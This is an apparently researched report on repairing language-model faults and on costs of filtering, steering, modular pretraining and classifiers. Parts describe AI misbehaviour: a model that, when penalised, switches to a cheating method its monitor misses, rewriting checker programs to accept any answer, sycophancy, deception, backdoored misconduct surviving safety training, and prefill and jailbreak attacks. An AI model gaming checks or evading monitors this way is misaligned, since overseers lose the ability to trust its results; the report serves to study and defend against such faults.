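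Each fault had three to five tests. If the original model scored s₀ on a test and the repaired one scored s, the repair closed a share (s − s₀)/(1 − s₀) of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A repair that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by fixing only part of the fault. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly harmed general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

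The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Reward hacking was the easiest fault to reduce and sycophancy the hardest. For every fault, the best method also improved the model's score on another test the agents had never seen. The agents' best methods beat the best proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, but the researchers had only one attempt per idea, while the agents had roughly 150 per fault.

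Nearly all the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own candid answers. According to Anthropic, the agents steered the model's activations away from flattery while it wrote those answers. Steering can therefore help make the training data for a permanent fix, and the developer no longer needs to steer the model after that training.

A later version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes a repair for deception. The small model could correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but it answered Sydney if a user offered a tip for a pleasing answer or if the text it had to continue already said so. The agents trained it on pairs of passages that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model learned to affirm the true statement and correct the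 false one, with no other difference between the passages to rely on. Training it to ignore added text would also have taught it to ignore harmless instructions about format. A developer could try something similar to the paired passages for flattery, by pairing the same request for feedback with a good poem and a bad one.

In a final experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet's best dataset, of about 2,400 examples, had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% probably overstates the repair, because Sonnet chose the dataset by its score on the same kind of audit that produced the figure. The early version had also already been trained on some alignment data.

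### How deep a repair goes

A model can pass its tests after a repair that changed very little. Qi and colleagues showed in 2025 that safety training often affects mainly the first few tokens of an answer. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is the product p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · …, so training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the first few factors. The model then opens with a refusal, but if an attacker supplies a compliant opening, it may continue much as it would have without the safety training. Qi and colleagues suggested training on answers that start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse.

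A fix for flattery could be similarly shallow. The model might stop opening with "What a lovely poem" but still not point out the poem's flaws.

Later training can also gradually weaken a repair. Ji and colleagues' theory suggests that small repairs are the most likely to be overridden by what the model learned in pretraining, and three million tokens of advice is tiny compared with the trillions in a pretraining corpus. Minder and colleagues' experiment with chemistry training is a good reason to keep the examples from each repair and include them in later updates. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

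Kutasov and colleagues also think that models revert to pretraining, but they think this happens whenever a model meets a situation that its safety training didn't cover, even if nobody has trained it further. Repeating the old examples won't help with that, so the developer needs training that covers more kinds of situation, or a better pretraining corpus for the model to fall back on.

### Faults that are easy to reverse

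Some faults take little further training to fix. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that training on a few hundred good examples could restore a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad ones. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe related work by Dupré la Tour, who found that training on bad advice suppresses internal features linked to explaining and advising. Reactivating these features made the model behave well again.

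The capacity for good behaviour had therefore remained in the model, much as knowledge can survive unlearning and circuit breaking. This persistence is a problem for a developer trying to remove knowledge but helps one trying to restore good behaviour.

In these experiments, researchers had caused the fault with a short period of fine-tuning. A fault that developed over a long run of reinforcement learning may be harder to remove. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that such training may entrench a character that brief fine-tuning only brings out, and warn that this could happen with bad characters as well as good ones. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that misconduct can also survive safety training. They had trained models to misbehave only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Safety training rarely contained the trigger, so it had little chance to correct the misconduct.

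### Fixing the cause or fixing the test

Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents only one test for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model is processing). The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two tests the team had never seen, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. Three teams with one jailbreak test each had the same problem. Some of their methods raised the score by making the model refuse more requests, and in the worst case the model complied with only 6% of harmless ones.

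Using several tests helps, but doesn't guarantee that the repair works. In another run on sycophancy, the researchers accepted only methods that a judge model considered surprising. The best of these methods beat the ordinary run on the benchmarks, but in open-ended audit conversations the model trained with it was barely less sycophantic than the model without this training. The developer therefore needs at least one test that isn't used to choose the repair, preferably one quite different from the training data.

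Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on the failing cases when the problem is narrow, such as one particular jailbreak, because those cases are more or less the whole fault. Blackmail, however, was a sign of a wider failure, and training on blackmail scenarios made that failure harder to detect.

To fix a wider failure, the developer has to find its cause. Training on a few thousand candid answers may suppress flattery for a while, but a lasting fix would also have to change the reward that produced it, as OpenAI did with the goblins. When a model gives dangerous help with biology, the cause is its knowledge, which refusal training doesn't remove.

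The cause of a fault may become harder to find. Lindsey reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which leaves investigators less to read when a model misbehaves. His team at Anthropic now puts much of its effort into examining activations to trace unwanted behaviour to its source.

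## Can training make a model easier to correct later?

Fine-tuning and steering start from whatever model pretraining produced, so a developer that expects to need them can prepare the model in advance. The 4chan experiment suggested that the choice of corpus can make later correction easier. Several other training methods are designed to do this, for instance by marking dangerous text in the corpus or by confining dangerous knowledge to weights that are easy to delete.

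### Marking unwanted text instead of deleting it

A model learns nothing from text that a filter removes. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) kept unwanted text in the corpus and labelled it, a method called conditional training. A program scored each sentence, or each line of code. The researchers put a "good" marker before segments that scored at or above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model trained on the text and markers together, so it learned both p(text | good) and p(text | bad). To get clean text, the developer prompts the model with the good marker.

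They tested it on models with 124 million weights, trained on 3.3 billion tokens of text, for three faults: toxic language, leaking personal details and breaking the style rules for Python code. The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. Filtering did slightly better on code style, but for both code style and personal details it reduced general ability more than any other method they tried.

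Adding the markers only in the second half of training was less effective than including them throughout. The score for leaking personal details was 0.0018 with late markers and 0.0013 with markers throughout. An automated attacker did as much damage in one round to a model with late markers as it did in ten rounds to the model with markers throughout, but the attacks were still getting more effective after ten rounds.

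The developer must choose the scoring program and the threshold before pretraining, and can then choose only between the two markers. A model trained with toxicity markers, for example, gives no extra control over flattery. Anyone who downloads the model can also begin a prompt with the bad marker.

### One step of SafeBeam

Sam and colleagues reused warning tags from Maini and colleagues, who had inserted them at about 5% of positions, chosen at random, in harmful pages and never in safe text. Because a tag could appear anywhere in a harmful passage, the model learned to estimate at each step how likely one was to come next, and this estimate serves as a built-in harm detector.

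Their decoding method, SafeBeam, modifies beam search, which writes several versions of an answer in parallel. At each step, beam search extends every version with its most likely next words and keeps the most probable results. Before beam search chooses which to keep, SafeBeam computes the probability that the tag would follow each extended version and discards the half for which it is highest.

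Suppose a user asks what to do about a noisy neighbour, and the model is keeping two versions of its reply. One begins "You could" (probability 0.5) and the other begins "Try" (0.3). The model evaluates three continuations of each. The numbers are invented.

| Extended answer | Probability of the text | Probability that the tag comes next |
|---|---|---|
| You could threaten | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.30 |
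| You could talk | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.02 |
| You could move | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Try scaring | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Try earplugs | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Try shouting | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.08 |

Ordinary beam search would keep "You could threaten" and "You could talk". SafeBeam discards the answers with "threaten", "scaring" and "shouting", then keeps "You could talk" and "Try earplugs", the two most probable of the remaining three.

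SafeBeam always discards half of the candidates, however safe or dangerous they are. If all six were dangerous, the two that remained would be too. Sam and colleagues also let the model stop as soon as it produces the tag, so the developer can show a standard refusal instead. SafeBeam needs extra computation because the model has to look one token ahead for every candidate, including those it discards.

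Maini and colleagues report that their full package reduced the attack success rate after further training on school mathematics from 38.8% to 8.4%. The rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons in the corpus accounted for much of this, lowering the rate to 20.0% without tags or SafeBeam. When the team used ordinary pretraining and introduced the tag only in instruction tuning, the rate was about 30%. That model apparently lacked the rewritten pages too, so introducing the tag late may not explain the whole difference. However, Sam and colleagues' results on start times also favoured early tagging for SafeBeam.

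After release, the developer can switch SafeBeam off or adjust the share of candidates it discards, but changing what the model learned to treat as harmful requires more training.

### Hundreds of controls

A developer that uses hand-picked tags and later wants to control something else has to label the corpus again and repeat pretraining. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by giving a three-billion-weight model 844 controls covering a wide range of subjects and styles. To make the controls, they took features from a sparse autoencoder, removed the unreliable ones and grouped the rest by meaning. During pretraining, the model received a list of controls marked as active or inactive in the next 256 or so tokens, and learned to use the list to predict those tokens.

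The controls reach the model through a separate channel that the prompt can't write to. An ordinary model has to infer from the context what kind of text it is continuing. If f is the kind of text, its prediction is

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context)

with the sum taken over the possible values of f. Anyone who writes part of the context can influence p(f | context), and so push the model towards a different kind of text. If the developer sets f, that factor disappears.

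To test this, the researchers steered the model towards a concept and had an automated attacker add text to the request to undo the steering. The model kept 92% of the steering's effect, while two stronger open models steered by prompts kept 26% and 19%. A fairer test compared two models of about 400 million weights trained on the same data, one with the control channel and one without. After several kinds of attack, the model with the channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2 for expressing the concept, and the model without it scored at most 0.83.

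The developer can describe a new behaviour in a sentence after release, and a small trained component translates the description into control settings. This is much more flexible than two markers, but labelling takes a lot of computation. The team reused 54 billion tokens of text nearly ten times, and estimates that labelling enough text to avoid repetition would take about half as much computation as pretraining. The control channel also gives little protection to an open-weight model, because someone who can alter the activations directly can weaken the steering about as much as they could ordinary steering.

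### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Gradient routing is meant to let a developer remove dangerous knowledge from a model even when they have failed to label some of the text. An ordinary training step calculates a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each weight. With gradient routing, the developer blocks some of these adjustments depending on the text. For example, text about viruses might change only a small reserved group of weights, which the developer can later set to zero.

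In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) found that the reserved part also picked up related material that nobody had assigned to it, an effect they call absorption. In a model with 303 million weights, they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the activations. Afterwards, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also lined up with that dimension. Their explanation is that once the reserved part has useful features for a subject, those features also help to predict unlabelled text on it. This reduces errors on that text, so the rest of the network learns less about the subject.

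One test of removal used a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories, where the unwanted stories were those that mentioned trees or forests. Routing removed more than filtering did when some of these stories were unlabelled, but filtering withstood retraining better when all of them were labelled. Routing also made the model worse at the stories it was meant to keep. Another test used a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed only 20 virology-related tokens. After deletion, some repair training, and retraining on two virology texts, the model's loss was still 0.18 higher on virology but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text.

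*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version that blocks updates to the weights without changing the rest of the calculation. Text labelled as dangerous updates only a reserved set of weights. For text labelled as safe, the model runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so it learns to work without them. Unlabelled text updates all the weights. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

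To measure how much knowledge leaks into θ_r, the researchers trained models on English and Spanish stories and then tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data, with their full effect on the model. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, though these are tiny models.

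They also tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The model trained with routing needed 92 million tokens of biology text to recover its knowledge of the subject, as many as a model whose filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. A model treated with RMU needed only 13 million. Routing slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5% to 6%, so the model may have relearned biology slowly partly because it was slightly weaker overall.

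### Modules for different users

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each dangerous subject its own removable module. Their main model had 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Training on text about a subject always updated that subject's module, but updated the shared weights only half the time.

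With a single training run, the modular model came close to matching five separately trained filtered models, each built for a different combination of subjects. The developer can switch on any combination of modules, so four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. A vaccine laboratory could get virology without computer security, and the developer could switch the virology module off if the laboratory lost its approval.

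The modules had their clearest advantage over filtering when half the training text had no labels. Neither method removed all knowledge of the target subjects, but filtering removed much less. On those subjects, the modular model did as well as an unfiltered model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through.

When the labels were complete, a simpler method worked about as well. In this method, the developer pretrains on filtered text and then trains a small adapter for each dangerous subject. But performance generally fell when several adapters ran together, which didn't happen with the modules.

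Roland and colleagues trained models with up to five billion weights and found that both filtering and modules removed more in larger models. They did only one run of each kind at two and five billion weights. They measured only how well the models predicted text, and don't know whether post-training would preserve the separation. Their retraining attack used only about half a million tokens per subject.

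The developer has to choose the subjects before pretraining, as with a filter, but it doesn't have to decide who may use them, and it doesn't need a perfect classifier. Before an open release, it can delete the modules, and people who download the model would then have to restore the knowledge themselves. But if someone steals the full model from the developer's servers, they get the modules too.

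### Routing bad conduct

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to reward hacking. They trained a model with eight billion weights on arithmetic puzzles in which it had to return both a solution and the program that checks it. The model could cheat in three ways, but the team's monitor could detect only one of them, which was rewriting the program to accept any answer.

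When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model switched to another method, which the monitor would have missed, and cheated on about 26% of puzzles. Routing left the reward unchanged, but any attempt that the monitor flagged updated only a removable adapter. During training, the model cheated in the detectable way on up to 38% of puzzles. After the researchers deleted the adapter, cheating of every kind fell to almost zero, and the model still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

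Training gave the model no incentive to fool the monitor, because detection carried no penalty. This could help against flattery, much of which any monitor would miss. The team hasn't tested that, and flattery may be harder to distinguish from ordinary politeness than cheating is from solving a puzzle. The developer also has to set up the adapter before the reinforcement learning that causes the fault, and can't add one after users complain.

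### Training a model to tolerate steering

Steering changes a model's activations in ways that did not occur during training, which is one reason it can damage unrelated abilities. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) present a method they call KL-then-steer, which trains the model to give its normal answers to harmless requests even while it is being steered.

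Let p₀(· | x) be the original model's probabilities for the next token after a harmless text x, and let p_θ,v(· | x) be those of the model in training with a steering vector v added. Training minimises the average, over many texts and vectors, of

D(p_θ,v ‖ p₀) = Σ p_θ,v(y | x) log [p_θ,v(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

where the sum runs over possible next tokens y. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and steering changes them to 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is about 0.22. If training brings the steered probabilities back to 0.75 and 0.25, it falls to about 0.007.

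Steering still worked on attacks after this training, although the model could have learned to ignore steering everywhere. Stickland and colleagues attribute this result to the training requests, which were ordinary questions that look very different from jailbreaks.

They tested the method on Llama-2-chat-7B, steering it towards refusing harmful requests. In the table, a prefill attack starts the model's answer with harmful text and lets the model continue. Quality is a score out of 10 for answers to ordinary questions.

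| Model | Steering strength | Jailbreak success | Prefill success | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | −0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| Preference training only | None | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer with preference training | −0.125 | 13.5% | 76% | 6.30 |

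Against jailbreaks, the prepared model got nearly the full benefit of steering with almost no loss of quality. Against prefill attacks, it needed the stronger steering setting, where the preparation prevented only about a quarter of the damage to quality. The researchers write in their summary that their best method prevents 44% of jailbreaks, but in their detailed results the rate falls from 20.3% to 13.5%, a cut of about a third. Preference training without any steering achieved most of that reduction.

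The result for flattery is more interesting. The training vectors represented concepts such as crime and anger, yet the same model also tolerated a vector against sycophancy. On multiple-choice questions where the user suggested an answer, steering cut the model's preference for that answer by 45% and improved accuracy. So the developer may not need to know which fault it will have to correct. It prepares the model once, then chooses the direction and strength of steering after release. (Agreeing with a suggested answer is only one form of flattery, and the test didn't cover undeserved praise.)

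A developer could also get much of the benefit without preparing the model, by steering only when a classifier flags a request. With a good classifier, the original model did about as well as the prepared model without one. But the classifier labelled about 30% of the attack test's prompts safe, so those got no steering.

Later work has tried other ways to reduce the damage. *STR* (2026) describes training a replacement for part of the layer where the steering acts. On Gemma-3-4B, this reduced the success rate of harmful requests against the steered model from 42% to 14% on tests held out from the replacement's training. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and train the steering vectors instead, which a developer could do entirely after release. They learn each vector's strength together with its direction, and apply it to only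 a few tokens of the prompt.

### Keeping the facts in a database

O'Brien and colleagues' results with biology abstracts suggest that a developer could also pair a filtered model with a database for approved users. The developer would keep the removed papers on its own servers. When an approved user asked a question, a search program would find relevant passages and add them to the prompt. The model would answer everyone else without those passages.

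Those results are only indirect evidence that this would work. The researchers supplied the right abstract each time, so the experiment didn't test whether a search would find it. It also didn't test long technical work, which might require a model with a broad grasp of the field and not just a few passages. Rathi and Radford's filtered models were also worse at making distinctions within medicine, which could make them worse at using specialised documents.

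Removable modules may suit such work better because the model learns the subject during pretraining. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that adding knowledge by fine-tuning may be less effective. The database is easier to change, though, because the developer can add a new paper, withdraw a dangerous one or give each user access to different documents without further training. The developer can also release the weights and keep the database private, and a thief who took only the weights would not get the facts in the database.

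The weakness is that attackers can paste in papers too. Shilov and colleagues expect the same attack to work on models with deleted weights. A developer running the model on its own servers can use a classifier to block such prompts from unapproved users.

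## What does each approach cost, and how fast does it act?

A developer pays for filtering, synthetic documents and further training once per model, but pays for a classifier or a longer system prompt in every conversation. Any of these methods can also make the model less capable.

### One model, filtered early or late

O'Brien and colleagues' models are a convenient size for comparing costs. Each has 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. A common rule puts the computation at six operations per weight per token:

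6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

O'Brien and colleagues counted about 3.1 × 10²² floating-point operations for training, a total that is high mainly because their software repeats some calculations to save memory. Building their two-stage filter and running it on the whole corpus took 2.6 × 10²⁰, or 0.83% of that total. A developer that discovers the need for a filter only after training also has to repeat the training run, which takes about 120 times as much computation as the filter.

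About two-thirds of the filter's computation went into building it, mostly by having language models label documents and write training examples. Filtering the corpus took less than a third, because the list of technical terms cleared more than 90% of documents without a GPU, the type of chip developers use for training.

Counting operations understates the cost of the filter. Training took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. Filtering occupied 80 of the same chips for a day and a half, which is 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18% of the training time. The chips were probably idle for much of that time, since searching text for words normally runs on ordinary processors. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use for Olmo 3, training would cost about $31,000 and filtering nearly $6,000. A better-organised filter could presumably get closer to the 0.83% given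 by the operation count.

Adding good documents late is much cheaper. Tice and colleagues' extra run used one billion tokens of continued pretraining, about 0.2% of the full run. At O'Brien and colleagues' training speed, that would take 28 GPU-hours and cost less than $60. Half of those tokens were synthetic, and writing them would cost about $250 at $500 per billion, several times more than training on them. The developer then has to repeat post-training, but the whole repair still costs a tiny fraction of starting again, which took Tice and colleagues about 20,000 H100-hours per model, or $40,000 at the same hourly price.

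### When does a running cost overtake a one-off cost?

A model uses about two operations per weight for each token it reads or writes, so the example model needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ per token. Suppose a safeguard adds 1% to this, roughly what the cheapest of Cunningham and colleagues' classifier systems adds. If a one-off measure takes C operations, the safeguard has used as much computation after N tokens, where

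N = C / (0.01 × 2 × 6.9 × 10⁹)

| One-off measure | Operations | Share of the training run | Tokens served before the safeguard costs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion tokens of continued pretraining | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.18% | 0.4 trillion |
| Filter, applied before training | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.83% | 1.9 trillion |
| Filter and a new training run | 3.2 × 10²² | 101% | 230 trillion |

A small company whose model handles a billion tokens a day could run the safeguard for more than a year before it cost as much as the continued pretraining, for five years before it cost as much as the filter, and for about 630 years before it cost as much as a new run. For a very busy service, the same three points come quickly. Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, reports that Google's interfaces for developers process about 19 billion tokens a minute. At that rate, the safeguard would overtake continued pretraining in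 22 minutes, the filter in under two hours and a new run in just over eight days. (Google spreads this traffic over many models, so this is an upper extreme.)

Model size hardly affects the last row, because training and serving compute both grow in proportion to it. Under the six-operation rule, a safeguard that adds 1% to serving compute will have used as much compute as the training run once the model has served 300 times as many tokens as it trained on. Its cost would match the cost of training somewhat sooner, because chips usually run less efficiently when serving users than when training a model.

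Two other corrections also add little computation, though the methods are not interchangeable. A 50-token instruction adds 1% to a conversation of 5,000 tokens, or less if the server stores and reuses its calculations for the instruction. A steering vector requires a few thousand additions per token, which is negligible beside 14 billion operations.

### Labels, experts and tests

For a small model, the computation may be the cheapest part. WMDP's papers and exam questions cost more than $200,000, over six times the price of the example training run. O'Brien and colleagues could use this collection because others had already paid for it. The experts had sorted about 74,000 of the 198,184 documents that trained their classifier, and language models wrote or labelled nearly all the rest.

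Rathi and Radford used existing models instead of experts to label their data. They sampled 8.2 million tokens from 128,000 documents to train the classifier. But the labelling models were far more capable than the models they were filtering data for. The developer of a leading model has no far more capable model to use, and may have to pay specialists to label material that its existing models can't judge reliably.

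Testing a repair can cost more than making it. A 2026 research proposal on Manifund, a site where people fund projects, budgets for models with three billion weights, at $3 per hour for an H200 chip. Pretraining one model on 500 billion tokens takes about 10,000 hours of chip time, or $30,000. Repairing a finished model with 16,000 preference examples takes about three hours, or $9. Testing each model costs around $70, which covers another eight hours of chip time and about $46 in fees for a language model to judge the answers. Changing something a fifth of the way through pretraining and training again from there would cost about $24,000. These are planned costs, but the differences are large enough that the comparison would hold even if the estimates were poor.

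Human testing takes additional time. People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's final classifier system, and a developer has to repeat at least some of that work whenever it changes its system substantially.

### What users lose

O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms needs almost no GPU time once it exists, but it deletes many harmless pages, which can reduce the model's general ability. The model averaged 55.5% on four general tests with the list alone, and 57.4% when the classifier checked the list's choices throughout training. The unfiltered model fell between the two, so differences of this size may be partly chance. If the gain is real, two points of general ability would be worth the extra computation, which is less than 1%.

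Synthetic documents lowered the average score by two to four points in Tice and colleagues' tests. Everyone who uses such a model gets the weaker version, including the great majority who would never have encountered the fault. A classifier doesn't change the model's abilities and affects only the exchanges it blocks, which were at most one in 2,000 for Anthropic's final system. But chemists and biologists probably get most of those refusals, and may get them often. The average refusal rate over all traffic is therefore a poor measure of how much a biology safeguard inconveniences the people it affects most.

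### The same sums for a leading model

Filtering takes a smaller share of training compute as models grow. The compute needed to filter a corpus depends on its length, while the compute needed to train on it depends on its length multiplied by the size of the model. Building the filter takes a fixed amount of work. O'Brien and colleagues' filter would take about 10²¹ operations to process the 5.7 trillion tokens of the larger Olmo 3, or 0.09% of the compute for the training run. A large developer could use a much better classifier and still keep filtering below 1%.

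Discovering the problem too late costs more when the run is larger. According to the research group Epoch AI, the largest run it knows of, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the computation behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run the size of Grok 4's would take 16,000 times as much computation as the example and, at the same price and efficiency, cost about $500 million. The real bill could easily be double, because O'Brien and colleagues got 56% of their chips' theoretical speed in pretraining, while Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that developers get 15% to 35%.

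A second training run would still cost much less than developing the model did. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a tenth of that went on the final training runs for released models. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and basic research. The developer wouldn't have to repeat that work to leave some virology out of the training data.

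Even so, a classifier looks cheap beside retraining. By Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on serving its models in 2025, so a classifier that added 1% to the cost of all that traffic would have cost $27 million that year. At that volume, it could run for 18 years for the price of a $500 million training run. Rising usage would shorten that period (the number of tokens Google processes each month rose sevenfold in the year to May 2026), but developers also replace their models long before 18 years are up. For a closed-weight model, it would rarely make sense to repeat pretraining only to add a filter. The developer can run a classifier until the next model is due, then filter that model's corpus, with the filtering itself as the only added cost.

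All the dollar figures go out of date quickly because GPU prices change. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise in rental prices for H100s. The ratio between the costs of two kinds of training is more stable, since the price of a GPU-hour affects both.

### From discovery to fix

*EngGPT2* (2026) reports that training took about 250,000 GPU-hours, or €500,000. Pretraining ran for about 23 days, midtraining for seven and post-training for around ten. Post-training used less than 2% of the GPU-hours but about a quarter of the days. During its nine days of post-training, the Olmo 3 team ran each stage several times with different settings. Extra chips speed up this kind of work less than pretraining, because people have to look at one result before they choose the next attempt.

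The table gives the time for each change after the developer has decided to make it.

| Change | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Within hours |
| Rollback | GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 24 hours |
| Finding a good set of repair examples, with AI agents | Early version of Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | 60 hours |
| Late training stage with moral comments | Minder and colleagues' three-billion-weight model, 2026 | 12 hours, then post-training |
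| Complete post-training | Olmo 3, 2025, and *EngGPT2*, 2026 | 9 to 10 days |
| All stages from the beginning | *EngGPT2*, 2026 | About 41 days |
| All stages from the beginning | Olmo 3, 2025 | About 56 days |

The late stage took 12 hours on 160 GPUs, and Minder and colleagues say that packing the data better would have removed most of the extra computation. Full runs may also be getting faster, as Pichai says Google's newest training chips allow it to train larger models in weeks instead of months. But a developer also has to prepare the data and test the model afterwards, and may have to wait for a busy cluster.

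Most companies don't start a new round of training for each complaint. Willison (2025) notes that GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch about a year earlier. A fault that can wait for the next scheduled update might therefore last two months or more, even if the repair takes three days.

Finding the cause can take longer than any of these steps. In November 2025, OpenAI first measured how often its models used the word "goblin", which had become 175% more common in ChatGPT after the release of GPT-5.1. The increase didn't seem alarming, and the company found the cause only after GPT-5.4 made the habit worse. That was too late for GPT-5.5, so at the end of April 2026, more than five months after the first measurement, OpenAI was still relying on a prompt to curb it. The flattery caused by an April 2025 update was much easier to notice, and OpenAI recognised it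 about three days after the update began.

Changing a prompt or rolling back a model is fast partly because the developer doesn't have to diagnose the problem first. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering model before it understood which reward had gone wrong. A developer has to find the cause before correcting the training data or the reward.

### What foresight is worth

Filtering can't deal with surprises like the goblins, but when the developer can name a danger in advance, it doesn't need to be very sure that the filter will matter. Suppose there is a probability p that it will later want the subject removed badly enough to retrain. Filtering now costs a fraction f of a training run, and waiting has an expected cost of p(1 + f), so filtering is cheaper if

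p > f / (1 + f)

If f is 0.83%, the threshold is a chance of one in 120. If f is 18%, the share of GPU time that O'Brien and colleagues' filter actually took, the threshold is about one in six. At the scale of a leading model, it is far lower than either.

The loss of training text limits filtering more than computation does. A developer could nearly have enough computing power to filter for every subject anyone can imagine, but if each filter deleted 5% of the documents and the subjects didn't overlap, ten filters would remove half of the corpus. The developer therefore has to choose a few subjects, and it will sometimes choose wrongly.

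Filtering too much is easier to correct than filtering too little. Rathi and Radford point out that a developer can train a filtered model on the missing material later, and that the model regains most of the lost ability early in that training. They suggest doing this to make a fully capable version for trusted users, but it would also help a developer that had filtered too much. A developer that had filtered too little could only use the late methods or start a new training run. If a subject is probably dangerous, this difference is a reason to filter when in doubt.

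Correction after release doesn't require such a guess about the subject, which is its main advantage for faults of conduct. Its drawback is the harm that can occur before the fix arrives. If a fault affects one conversation in 1,000 and the service handles a million conversations a day, a correction that takes five days allows 5,000 bad answers. If the fault is flattery, most of those answers will do little harm. If it involves dangerous biology, a single answer might be enough to cause serious harm, and even a rollback the next morning wouldn't undo what that person had learned.
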